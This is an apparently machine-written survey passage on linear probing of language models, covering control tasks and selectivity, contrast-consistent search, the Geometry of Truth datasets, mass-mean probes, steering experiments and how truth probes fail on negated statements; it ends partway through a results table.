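# Linear probing evidence for truth, space and time directions in language models

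## What a linear probe measures, and why its score is disputed

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity, without changing the network, to predict some property of its input. In 2022 and 2023, probes on large language models could predict whether a statement was true, where a place was and when a person had lived. Many researchers took this as evidence that the models represent truth, space and time as directions in their internal state. Others objected that a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model represents. The dispute began earlier, over probes for grammar, and most of the arguments on both sides come from that debate.

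### Activations, directions and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token and every layer it computes a vector of numbers, the activation. Researchers usually take this vector from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one step of the sum as

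h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention output + MLP output,

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector on its own.

A direction is a fixed vector in the same space. Projecting an activation onto it means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a single number. For example, projecting the activation (2, −1, 3) onto the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6, and projecting (−1, 4, 0) onto it gives −0.6. If past-tense sentences mostly gave values above 1 and present-tense sentences mostly gave values below 1, this direction would separate the tenses. The same arithmetic applies to real activations, which have hundreds or thousands of entries.

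A probe finds such a direction from labelled examples. For a yes/no label, the usual method is logistic regression, which turns the projection into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities fit the labels. For a quantity such as a latitude or a year, ridge regression picks the w and b that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, Σ(y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖². Thousands of weights can fit a few hundred labels perfectly by chance, so the penalty is needed to limit overfitting, and the probe should be scored on examples not used in training.

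Linear probing is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to a 2013 finding that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that researchers use it to mean different things. The strong version, that models encode every concept as a direction, is false, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that models encode some concepts this way, because any counterexample could be a concept the claim doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim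 tied to a single model, layer, feature and dataset, so that evidence can refute it.

### Three claims behind one score

A high probe score can be used to support three different claims. The weakest is that the label is decodable, meaning that a linear function of the activations can recover it. A stronger claim is that the model computes the label and represents it separately from the many things that correlate with it. The strongest is that the model uses this representation, so that changing it changes the output.

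Work on the board game Othello shows how the first two can differ. Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a small transformer trained on game records. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when the researchers labelled each square as black or white, but 99 per cent when they labelled it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, as Lee and colleagues recount. Colour and ownership determine each other once one knows whose turn it is, so the model contained the information about colour but encoded it in terms of ownership.

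Lee and colleagues distinguish how a representation forms (the step from input to activation) from how it is used (the step from activation to output), and only experiments that alter the activations provide evidence about use. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding includes use in the definition of representation. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding's criteria require that the activations carry information about a property and that the system use that information for its task; a further criterion concerns misrepresentation. Lee and colleagues' survey has a looser definition, under which a feature counts as "linearly represented" if some linear formula predicts it within a set tolerance, though a sceptic would say this shows only that the feature can be decoded.

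A model that stores a concept as a direction may not store it along the probe's weights. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model adds (1, 0) to its activation for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". A probe that detects "cat" and ignores "happy" needs the weights (1, −1), which differ from the vector the model adds for "cat". Adding those weights to an activation would raise "cat" by two units and lower "happy" by one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a vector that reads a feature and a vector that shifts it are different mathematical objects, and that treating them as one requires an extra assumption about lengths and angles in the space. A failed attempt to steer a model with probe weights is therefore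 weaker evidence against a stored direction than it looks.

There are two competing interpretations of probe results. The first is that the model represents the variable as a direction, and the probe has found that direction or one close to it. The argument is that a linear formula is too simple to work out tense or truth from raw text, so the model must have already computed the variable. Representing a variable linearly is also useful because the next layer can then read it in a single step. The second interpretation is that the probe shows only that the variable can be recovered from the activations. The activations retain a lot of information about the input, much of it correlated with the label, and a probe with enough weights can combine those correlates to predict the label.

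The sceptics' objection applies even to a well-run experiment. If the activations preserve the input without loss, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Measuring information in the technical sense doesn't help, because processing a sentence cannot add information about its label that the sentence lacked. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which carries exactly as much information about its topic as the plain text but makes the topic harder to extract. A probe can learn to do some of that extraction itself. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that correlations are easy to find. A high score on its own therefore doesn't show whether the model or the probe worked out the label.

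### Measuring the probe's share

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. They first trained a probe on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that use context, to tag parts of speech in a standard corpus of newspaper text, using 45 tags. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) was given a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. "The" might be tagged as a verb, for example, and "dog" as a preposition. Since these tags follow no linguistic rule, a probe can get them right only by learning which tag goes with each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

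| Probe and input | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On real tags, the linear probe and the small network with one hidden layer score within a tenth of a point of each other. On random tags, the network is more than twenty points ahead, so it could have reached its 97.3 per cent on real tags largely by memorising words. The linear probe is less able to memorise, but its 71.2 per cent on random tags shows that it can still do so to a considerable extent. Hewitt and Liang also found that the network often mistagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. They suspect that it built this label by combining a sign that the word was plural with a sign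 that it was a name.

Accuracy and selectivity rank the two layers differently. Layer 1 beat layer 2 by 0.6 points on real tags, and earlier studies had concluded that it represents parts of speech better. Yet layer 2 had the higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang proposed that a word's identity is easier to read off layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes there rely on it. The untrained network in the last row, which had random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, fits this explanation, since it nearly matches layer 2 on accuracy but has much lower selectivity.

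Two years later Hewitt and colleagues tested the proposal directly. They gave the probe a static word embedding (one fixed vector per word, without context) alongside the activation, then subtracted what the probe could do with the embedding alone to isolate the activation's own contribution. For coarse part-of-speech tags, layer 1's lead shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Word identity thus explained about half the gap, but layer 1 stayed slightly ahead. Selectivity had therefore given good reason to doubt the lead, but would have been a poor guide to the layers' ranking.

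### Encoded without need

Selectivity addresses one weakness of probing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021; journal version 2022) describes the others. An accuracy of 87.8 means little without knowing what the majority class, static embeddings or an untrained network would score, and how well a dedicated system could do. Conclusions also depend on the classifier, since the ranking of two models can flip when researchers measure selectivity instead of accuracy. Each result applies to one trained model and one dataset, though papers tend to state it as a finding about tasks and architectures. Researchers must also choose the property in advance, usually one that already has labels, so a probe can confirm a guess but rarely suggests a new one. A wrong guess can make a probe miss what the model does represent, as happened with the Othello probes for black and white.

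The most serious limitation Belinkov lists is that probing shows only correlation. Experiments testing whether models use the information that probes find had produced mixed results. One group used a probe to adjust a model's activations and improved its handling of subject–verb agreement, which suggests that the probe had found something the model used. Another group removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not reliably cause a large loss in the model's performance.

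Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can detect a property that a model does not need for its task. They trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data came from a large dataset, from which they kept only pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision. They also trained the same encoders on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then trained probes to predict tense from each encoder's representations. For one typical encoder, probe accuracy was 82.8 per cent after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after mixed-tense training, with chance at 50. Memorised words cannot explain this, because the words that marked tense in the probe's training data did not appear in its test data.

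Part of the explanation was that the encoders started from word vectors that came from other text and already encoded tense. With random starting vectors, the scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8, still above chance and nearly equal. In an artificial version of the experiment that used strings of letters, a probe could detect a letter that the experimenters had inserted at random and that was irrelevant to the task. The probe did less well when the encoder was small, so encoders with spare capacity seem to retain information that the task doesn't require.

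These encoders were small networks trained for one narrow task, and the probes had a hidden layer of 200 units. A language model has to predict every kind of text, so tense or a city's location probably helps with some sentence. Ravichander and colleagues do not show that large models encode such information without using it. They show that a high probe score does not establish that a model uses the information. In their table of proper and improper uses, Barez and colleagues still accept probes for establishing that information is present and for suggesting hypotheses, but not as evidence that a model relies on it.

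### Replies, and where the control stops working

Defenders of probing can accept most of this criticism and use only linear probes. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, these were the most selective, even against flexible probes tuned to memorise less. Forcing the linear probe through a ten-dimensional bottleneck raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued the opposite, that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of what a model knows about a property. A restricted probe undercounts the information in a model, but Hewitt and colleagues maintain that the restriction is itself the hypothesis being tested when the aim is to learn how the model lays that information out. A linear probe that fails may still have missed information present in another form, since probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones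 at finding which word in a sentence governs another.

A more damaging objection is that the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang held that the probe must learn the random tags itself, because nothing in the activations corresponds to them. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running the control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. If the control measured only the probe, the two scores should agree. Accuracy for a logistic probe fell from 48.8 per cent on the trained model to 35.8 on the random one, and for a probe with hidden layers from 69.6 to 45.7. The control score therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify a word from its activations. Hewitt and Liang's own control scores also varied by layer, with one kind of probe scoring 71.2 on the first and 65.2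 on the second. Selectivity is best read as a joint property of probe and activations. It remains useful for comparing two probes on the same activations, but is much less useful for comparing two models.

The random-label control cannot detect memorisation in probes for truth, space and time as it can in probes for words. A probe that has memorised a random tag for "dog" can use it again when "dog" appears in the test set, but whole statements do not recur, and neither do place names in a dataset that lists each city once. If every statement is given a random truth value, or every city a random latitude, even a probe that memorised all its training labels will score at chance on the test, so selectivity is just the ordinary score minus a constant. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shows this pattern in a three-way task about the evidence a model has for its answer. With shuffled labels,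 average accuracy was 0.332, close to the one-third expected by chance, for models whose real scores ran from 0.69 to 0.91. This shows that the real labels correlate with something systematic in the activations, which could come from wording as well as meaning.

Belinkov recognized this limit and, for sentences, recommended the method of Ravichander and colleagues, which trains the model on data where the property does not vary. This is hard to do for truth in a large language model because it would require a training corpus with no false statements.

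The alternative is to redesign the random labels to control for whatever shortcut a probe might use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends the original method to quantities by giving each n-gram, a short run of words, a random value. This works because n-grams, like words, can recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a control to states along a model's written reasoning. Its probes separated successful states from failed ones, but they could have done so by inferring how far along the reasoning each state was. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. The probes trained on real labels scored higher than this control in all 50 cases, by a mean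 of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other in AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). A comparable control for statements would have to preserve any information about the label in their wording, and one for cities would have to preserve any information about a city's location in the words that usually appear near its name.

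## The case for a truth direction

A model trained to imitate human text may reproduce common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may produce errors that the raters miss. Researchers have therefore looked for a sign of truth inside the model that does not depend on what the model writes. The case that this sign is a direction in activation space rests mainly on two papers. One found a direction without using any truth labels, and the other used labels but kept the statements so simple that little varied except their truth.

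### Finding a direction without labels

An ordinary probe is trained on statements that people have labeled true or false, so it cannot be trained on statements that people are unable to judge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels with the logical rule that the answer to a clear yes/no question cannot be both "Yes" and "No". Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction along which a model's activations satisfy this rule.

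CCS starts from contrast pairs. Each pair consists of a question, such as "Are cats mammals?", followed by "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. The researchers run the model on both versions and record the activation at the last token, usually in the last layer. One version is true and the other false, but CCS uses no labels showing which.

The two activations also differ for a trivial reason, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract from every "Yes" activation the mean of all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for the "No" group:

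h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻.

Both groups now have a mean of zero, so they no longer form two separate clusters. Each answer is represented by its difference from its group's average.

A linear probe then turns each centred activation into a probability that the text is true, p = σ(θ·h̃ + b), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in logistic regression. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

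consistency loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]²

confidence loss = min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The probabilities should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, or 0.04. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything has a consistency loss of 0, so it would score better on consistency alone, even though it cannot answer any question. Its confidence loss of 0.25 makes it score worse overall. The confidence loss is not enough on its own either, because a probe could minimize it by giving 0 to both answers.

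To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability of "Yes", p(Yes) and 1 − p(No). In the first example this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

CCS sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true, because the losses would have been the same if the probe had given 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No". Burns and colleagues suggested a way to identify the true group using logic alone. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group it falls into must be the false one. In their experiments, they used a simpler method and reported whichever labelling scored higher on the test set. The scores therefore rely on a small amount of label information and cannot fall below 50 per cent.

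### How much CCS recovered

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared CCS with the models' own answers, calibrated by shifting the threshold until each of the two answers came up half the time. They used a logistic regression trained on the true labels as a ceiling.

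| Model | Own answers, calibrated | CCS | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. CCS beat the models' own answers by four points on average, but over 60% of that gain came from T5, and CCS did worse on RoBERTa. CCS was also less sensitive to the phrasing of the question, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers. The supervised probe scored 12.5 points higher than CCS, so CCS missed much of what a linear probe could decode from the same activations.

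Burns and colleagues also wanted to show that the direction carried information that the outputs lacked. They put absurd answers in front of each question, such as that human life expectancy in the United States is 10 years, or that telescopes work by beams that the eye emits. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

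The experiment is only weak evidence that UnifiedQA represents the correct answer internally when it gives a wrong one. The prefix had little effect on most of the other models. Correct answers in the prefix had much the same effect on the models as absurd ones, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual, rather than because it was imitating false answers. The result also depended on which activations the probe used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The CCS score held up on encoder activations but fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent on decoder activations, about as much as the score for the model's own answers.

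Another experiment separated activations from outputs more cleanly. The researchers took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words and gave it film and product reviews with the sentiment label in the middle of the prompt and no words missing. This left little reason to expect the output at the last token to contain useful information about sentiment. A classifier built from those outputs reached 71.6 per cent accuracy, while CCS reached 93.7 per cent. The test covered a single dataset of Amazon reviews, on which CCS did unusually well anyway.

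The evidence for a general truth direction came from testing probes on kinds of data they were not trained on. CCS trained only on the Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent on the other datasets, slightly better than when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. A direction specific to sentiment would probably not pick out correct story endings. The researchers centred the activations separately for each dataset, so the result is evidence for a shared direction but does not show whether a single threshold would work across datasets.

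The direction was also easy to find. Burns and colleagues subtracted the two centred activations in each contrast pair and took the top principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. This method used neither labels nor the CCS loss and still scored 70.1 per cent. The result suggests that truth is a strong signal in the activations, though the contrast pairs had already removed most other sources of variation.

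Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes the model can judge the input and is actually doing so while it reads. They did not test it on a model that was lying. The loss also has no term specific to truth, so any property that holds for exactly one answer in each pair would satisfy it. A later proof showed that CCS can fit arbitrary features.

### Statements that differ in little but truth

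The datasets that Burns and colleagues used contain long, varied and sometimes ambiguous texts, which makes it hard to tell what a direction has picked up. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built simpler ones. Each followed a fixed template on one topic:

- *cities*: "The city of Baghdad is in China."
- *sp_en_trans*: "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'."
- *larger_than* and *smaller_than*: "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four."

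They made negated versions of the first two by adding "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". They chose countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so that a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than one ending in another country. This removes one clue in the wording, and a later audit looked for others. They also took three messier collections of factual claims from earlier work as harder tests.

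Before training any probe, Marks and Tegmark looked for where a model might store a statement's truth. They used Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). They gave the 13B model two statements about cities, each marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and copied activations from this run into the first run, one at a time. If copying an activation pushes the answer towards TRUE, that activation must carry information the model uses to answer.

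Three groups of activations had this effect. One was at the city's name and probably encoded the city. Another, late in the model, already encoded the word "TRUE" or "FALSE". The third was at the end of the statement and its full stop, where the model had processed the whole claim but not yet produced an answer. Marks and Tegmark thought this third group probably represented truth, and used its activations from then on. The pattern was less regular in the 70B model, where it appeared for cities but not for translations.

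They next removed the worked examples, so that nothing in the prompt asked about truth, and plotted the top two principal components of each dataset. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. This partly answers the objection that a probe with thousands of weights can combine incidental features that correlate with the label, because principal components are computed without labels and two are too few for memorising hundreds of statements. However, the datasets were designed so that little besides truth varied, and in the companies data the three visible clusters corresponded to three sentence templates.

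Transfer was stronger than in the earlier work. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish–English translations correctly in both the 13B and the 70B model, even though the two datasets share no topic and almost no words.

### Directions that do not line up

Other pairs of datasets that should have separated along the same direction did not. In the middle layers of the 13B model, true and false statements separated along roughly perpendicular axes in *cities* and its negations. They separated along opposite directions in *larger_than* and *smaller_than*, so a probe using the direction from one would tend to reverse the labels on the other. A feature for "the first number is bigger" would produce this result, because it matches truth in *larger_than* and falsehood in *smaller_than*. In the 70B model, these two datasets shared a direction.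 The 7B model grouped their statements by surface details such as the word "eighty".

Marks and Tegmark explained the pattern with two features. One correlates with truth in both datasets, while the other correlates with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. For statements about cities, the second feature could be close association, since "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

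Two coordinates are enough to see how this works. Let the first feature separate true from false statements by an amount a, and the second by an amount b. The step from the average false statement to the average true one is then (a, b) for plain statements and (a, −b) for negated ones, and the cosine of the angle between the steps is

(a² − b²)/(a² + b²).

If association dominates, the cosine is close to −1 and the datasets separate in opposite directions. If the two features are equally strong, the cosine is 0 and the axes are perpendicular. If truth dominates, the cosine is close to 1 and the axes line up. The city statements in the 13B model went through all three stages in order from the early layers to the late ones. The formula also shows why training on statements together with their negations helps, because averaging (a, b) and (a, −b) leaves (a, 0), which contains only the shared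 feature.

On this account, larger models and later layers represent more abstract properties. The account fits the plots well, though the second feature was inferred from the same plots. It also implies that a probe trained on one narrow dataset may find a direction that matches truth only on that dataset. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) later described a range of directions from general to domain-specific.

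### Truth or probable text

Language models are trained to predict text, so a direction that separates true from false statements might reflect only how likely each statement is as text. Truth and likelihood are nearly impossible to tell apart in the plain datasets, where a statement's truth correlated with the log probability the 70B model assigned to it at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations.

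Negation reverses the correlation between probability and truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns the highest probability to "France" among countries, which makes the sentence false. The correlation was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that tracked probability would therefore tend to mislabel negated statements, yet truth probes on the 70B model often classified them well.

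To test whether probability could explain the results, Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset called *likely*. It contains text with no factual claim, generated by LLaMA-13B (a model from the generation before Llama-2), that ends in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. Probes trained on this dataset did not classify true and false statements accurately, so probability alone is a poor explanation. However, the true and false statements were all simple and uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that such data cannot distinguish "true" from "widely believed" or "verifiable".

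### Mass-mean probes

A probe can classify well while pointing away from the direction in which the model stores the feature, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy". Marks and Tegmark argued that logistic regression is prone to this and proposed the mass-mean probe instead. Its direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

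A two-dimensional case shows the difference. Suppose that truth moves the activation along the first axis, so that the mean difference is (2, 0). Some other feature, unrelated to truth, adds equal amounts to both coordinates and varies a lot between statements. With a little noise, the covariance within each class is

Σ = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]].

The mass-mean direction is (2, 0), exactly the direction in which truth moves the activation. But the other feature adds variation along this direction, so the two classes overlap, with means only 1.9 standard deviations apart. If the data were normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means would classify about 83 per cent of statements correctly.

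A better classifier uses the second coordinate to cancel the nuisance. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance, Σ⁻¹θ, gives a direction proportional to (1.1, −1). Along this corrected direction, the classes are 4.6 standard deviations apart and accuracy rises to about 99 per cent. The direction is suitable for reading the feature in this dataset but not for changing it, because it points 42 degrees away from the direction along which truth is stored. Marks and Tegmark used the corrected direction when the test data resembled the training data, and the plain mean difference otherwise. They also proved that logistic regression finds the corrected direction when the classes are bell-shaped and have the same covariance.

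### Changing the activations

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the direction a probe finds by adding it to the activations over the end of a false statement. The prompt gave a few translations marked TRUE or FALSE, then a false one for the model to mark. They also subtracted the direction from the activations for true statements. They reported a normalised effect, where 0 means the model's answers did not change and 1 means it marked false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally marks true ones. For example, the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE might average −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a gap of 1.2. If the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.42, an increase of 1.02, the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85.

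That was the effect of the mass-mean direction in the 13B model when the training data were *cities* and its negations. The effect of turning true statements into false ones was 0.97. The corresponding figures for logistic regression were 0.33 and 0.52. The directions came from sentences about cities but changed the model's judgement of Spanish vocabulary, which is better evidence for a shared representation than transfer accuracy alone.

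An earlier version of the paper, with slightly different figures for the same model, shows the influence of the training data:

| Training data | Logistic regression, false to true | Logistic regression, true to false | Mass-mean, false to true | Mass-mean, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cities* | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| *cities* and negations | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| *likely* | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

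Adding the negations increased every effect, as the two-feature explanation predicts. The gap between the methods is harder to interpret because their steps differed in size as well as direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement's activation would give the same probe output as the average true statement's. In the two-dimensional example, the mass-mean step would be (2, 0) and the logistic regression step about (1.1, −1.0), which covers little more than half the distance along the truth axis. This difference in distance could explain some of the advantage of mass-mean probes.

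The last row is the hardest to reconcile with a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark described the effect of the *likely* directions as much smaller than that of directions trained on true and false statements. This is right for logistic regression, but the mass-mean direction from *likely* had an effect of 0.68, compared with 0.77 for the one from *cities*. The *likely* data contained no factual claims, and probes trained on it classified truth poorly. Probable and true text may share part of a direction, since they usually coincide in plain statements. A large enough push at this point in the model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to truth, which would then explain some of the effect in the other rows.

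## Whether truth probes track truth

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may detect truth, or only something that accompanied truth in its training data. This doubt is greatest for CCS, which is trained without labels that could rule out other features. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. It also reports cases in which CCS learned features unrelated to truth.

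### What the CCS loss allows

Let h be any feature that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Take a probe that gives p(Yes) = h and p(No) = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because h is either 0 or 1.

The probe's answer, the average of p(Yes) and 1 − p(No), equals h. A probe that sorts questions by their number of letters therefore has the same loss as one that sorts them by the correct answer.

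The proof does not show that CCS would find such a probe. CCS uses linear probes, and the activations may contain no direction for the number of letters. Even if they do, training might not find it. The result depends on which features stand out in the activations, and only experiments can determine that.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. Each prompt contained a film review and ended by calling it "positive" or "negative". CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. When the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent for all three methods. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their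 random starting weights.

Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word, so a direction for "Banana" would give them the same probability, which the consistency loss penalises. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggested that CCS can still find the word because the model also represents combinations of features. Let s be +1 if the prompt calls the review positive and −1 if it calls it negative, and let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The product s·w has opposite signs in the two halves of every pair, as CCS requires, and it reveals which word the prompt contains. Centring the activations doesn't remove it, because it averages to zero within each group.

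Truth has the same form as s·w. If t is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, the completed prompt is true when s·t = 1. The CCS loss does not favour s·t over s·w, so the probe tends to learn whichever varies more.

In a second experiment with a more natural distraction, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and said, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result without representing her opinion, by checking whether the two sentiment words in the prompt matched. The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned version of T5, where it became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

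In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed her misclassifying companies because she disliked capitalism. For texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while the simpler methods mostly gave the right topic. Laurito and colleagues could not replicate this result on three other models.

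Laurito and colleagues reproduced the random-word failure and partly repaired it. Their method averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels any component with opposite signs in the two, including truth. It then groups the pairs by what remains, such as the added word, and centres each group separately. On Mistral-7B this raised CCS accuracy from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained on labels. They acknowledge that the method would not distinguish the model's representation of what is true from its representation of what a character believes.

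The loss may have contributed little to CCS's original success. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, reanalysed the results of Burns and colleagues and argued that almost all the performance came from the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues' principal-component method, which does not use the CCS loss, performed about 97 to 98 per cent as well as CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, which performs about as well as the original. The result no longer depends on random starting weights, but identifying it with truth still requires some other justification.

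### Negation and the choice of layer

Training a probe on truth labels prevents the Banana mistake, since a randomly inserted word does not predict whether a statement is true. But the probe can still learn a feature that predicts truth only in the training data. Negation is a simple test for such features because it reverses a statement's truth but keeps nearly all its words.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested a kind of probe that earlier researchers had used on plain factual statements. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that these probes lost roughly 20 per cent of their accuracy on negated statements. The probes were small nonlinear networks, so the problem is not limited to linear probes.

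Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler replied in *Truth Is Universal* (2024) that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, similar to Marks and Tegmark's two features. The subspace contains a general truth direction and one that depends on polarity (whether a statement is affirmed or negated). A probe trained only on affirmed statements learns a mixture of the two directions and can fail on negated statements.

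The balance between these directions changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers did well on negated statements.

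At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 would have found at most a weak general truth direction, and one who looked only at the later layers might have missed the problem with negation.

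In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the failures to weak models. They trained probes on affirmed statements about six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
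| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

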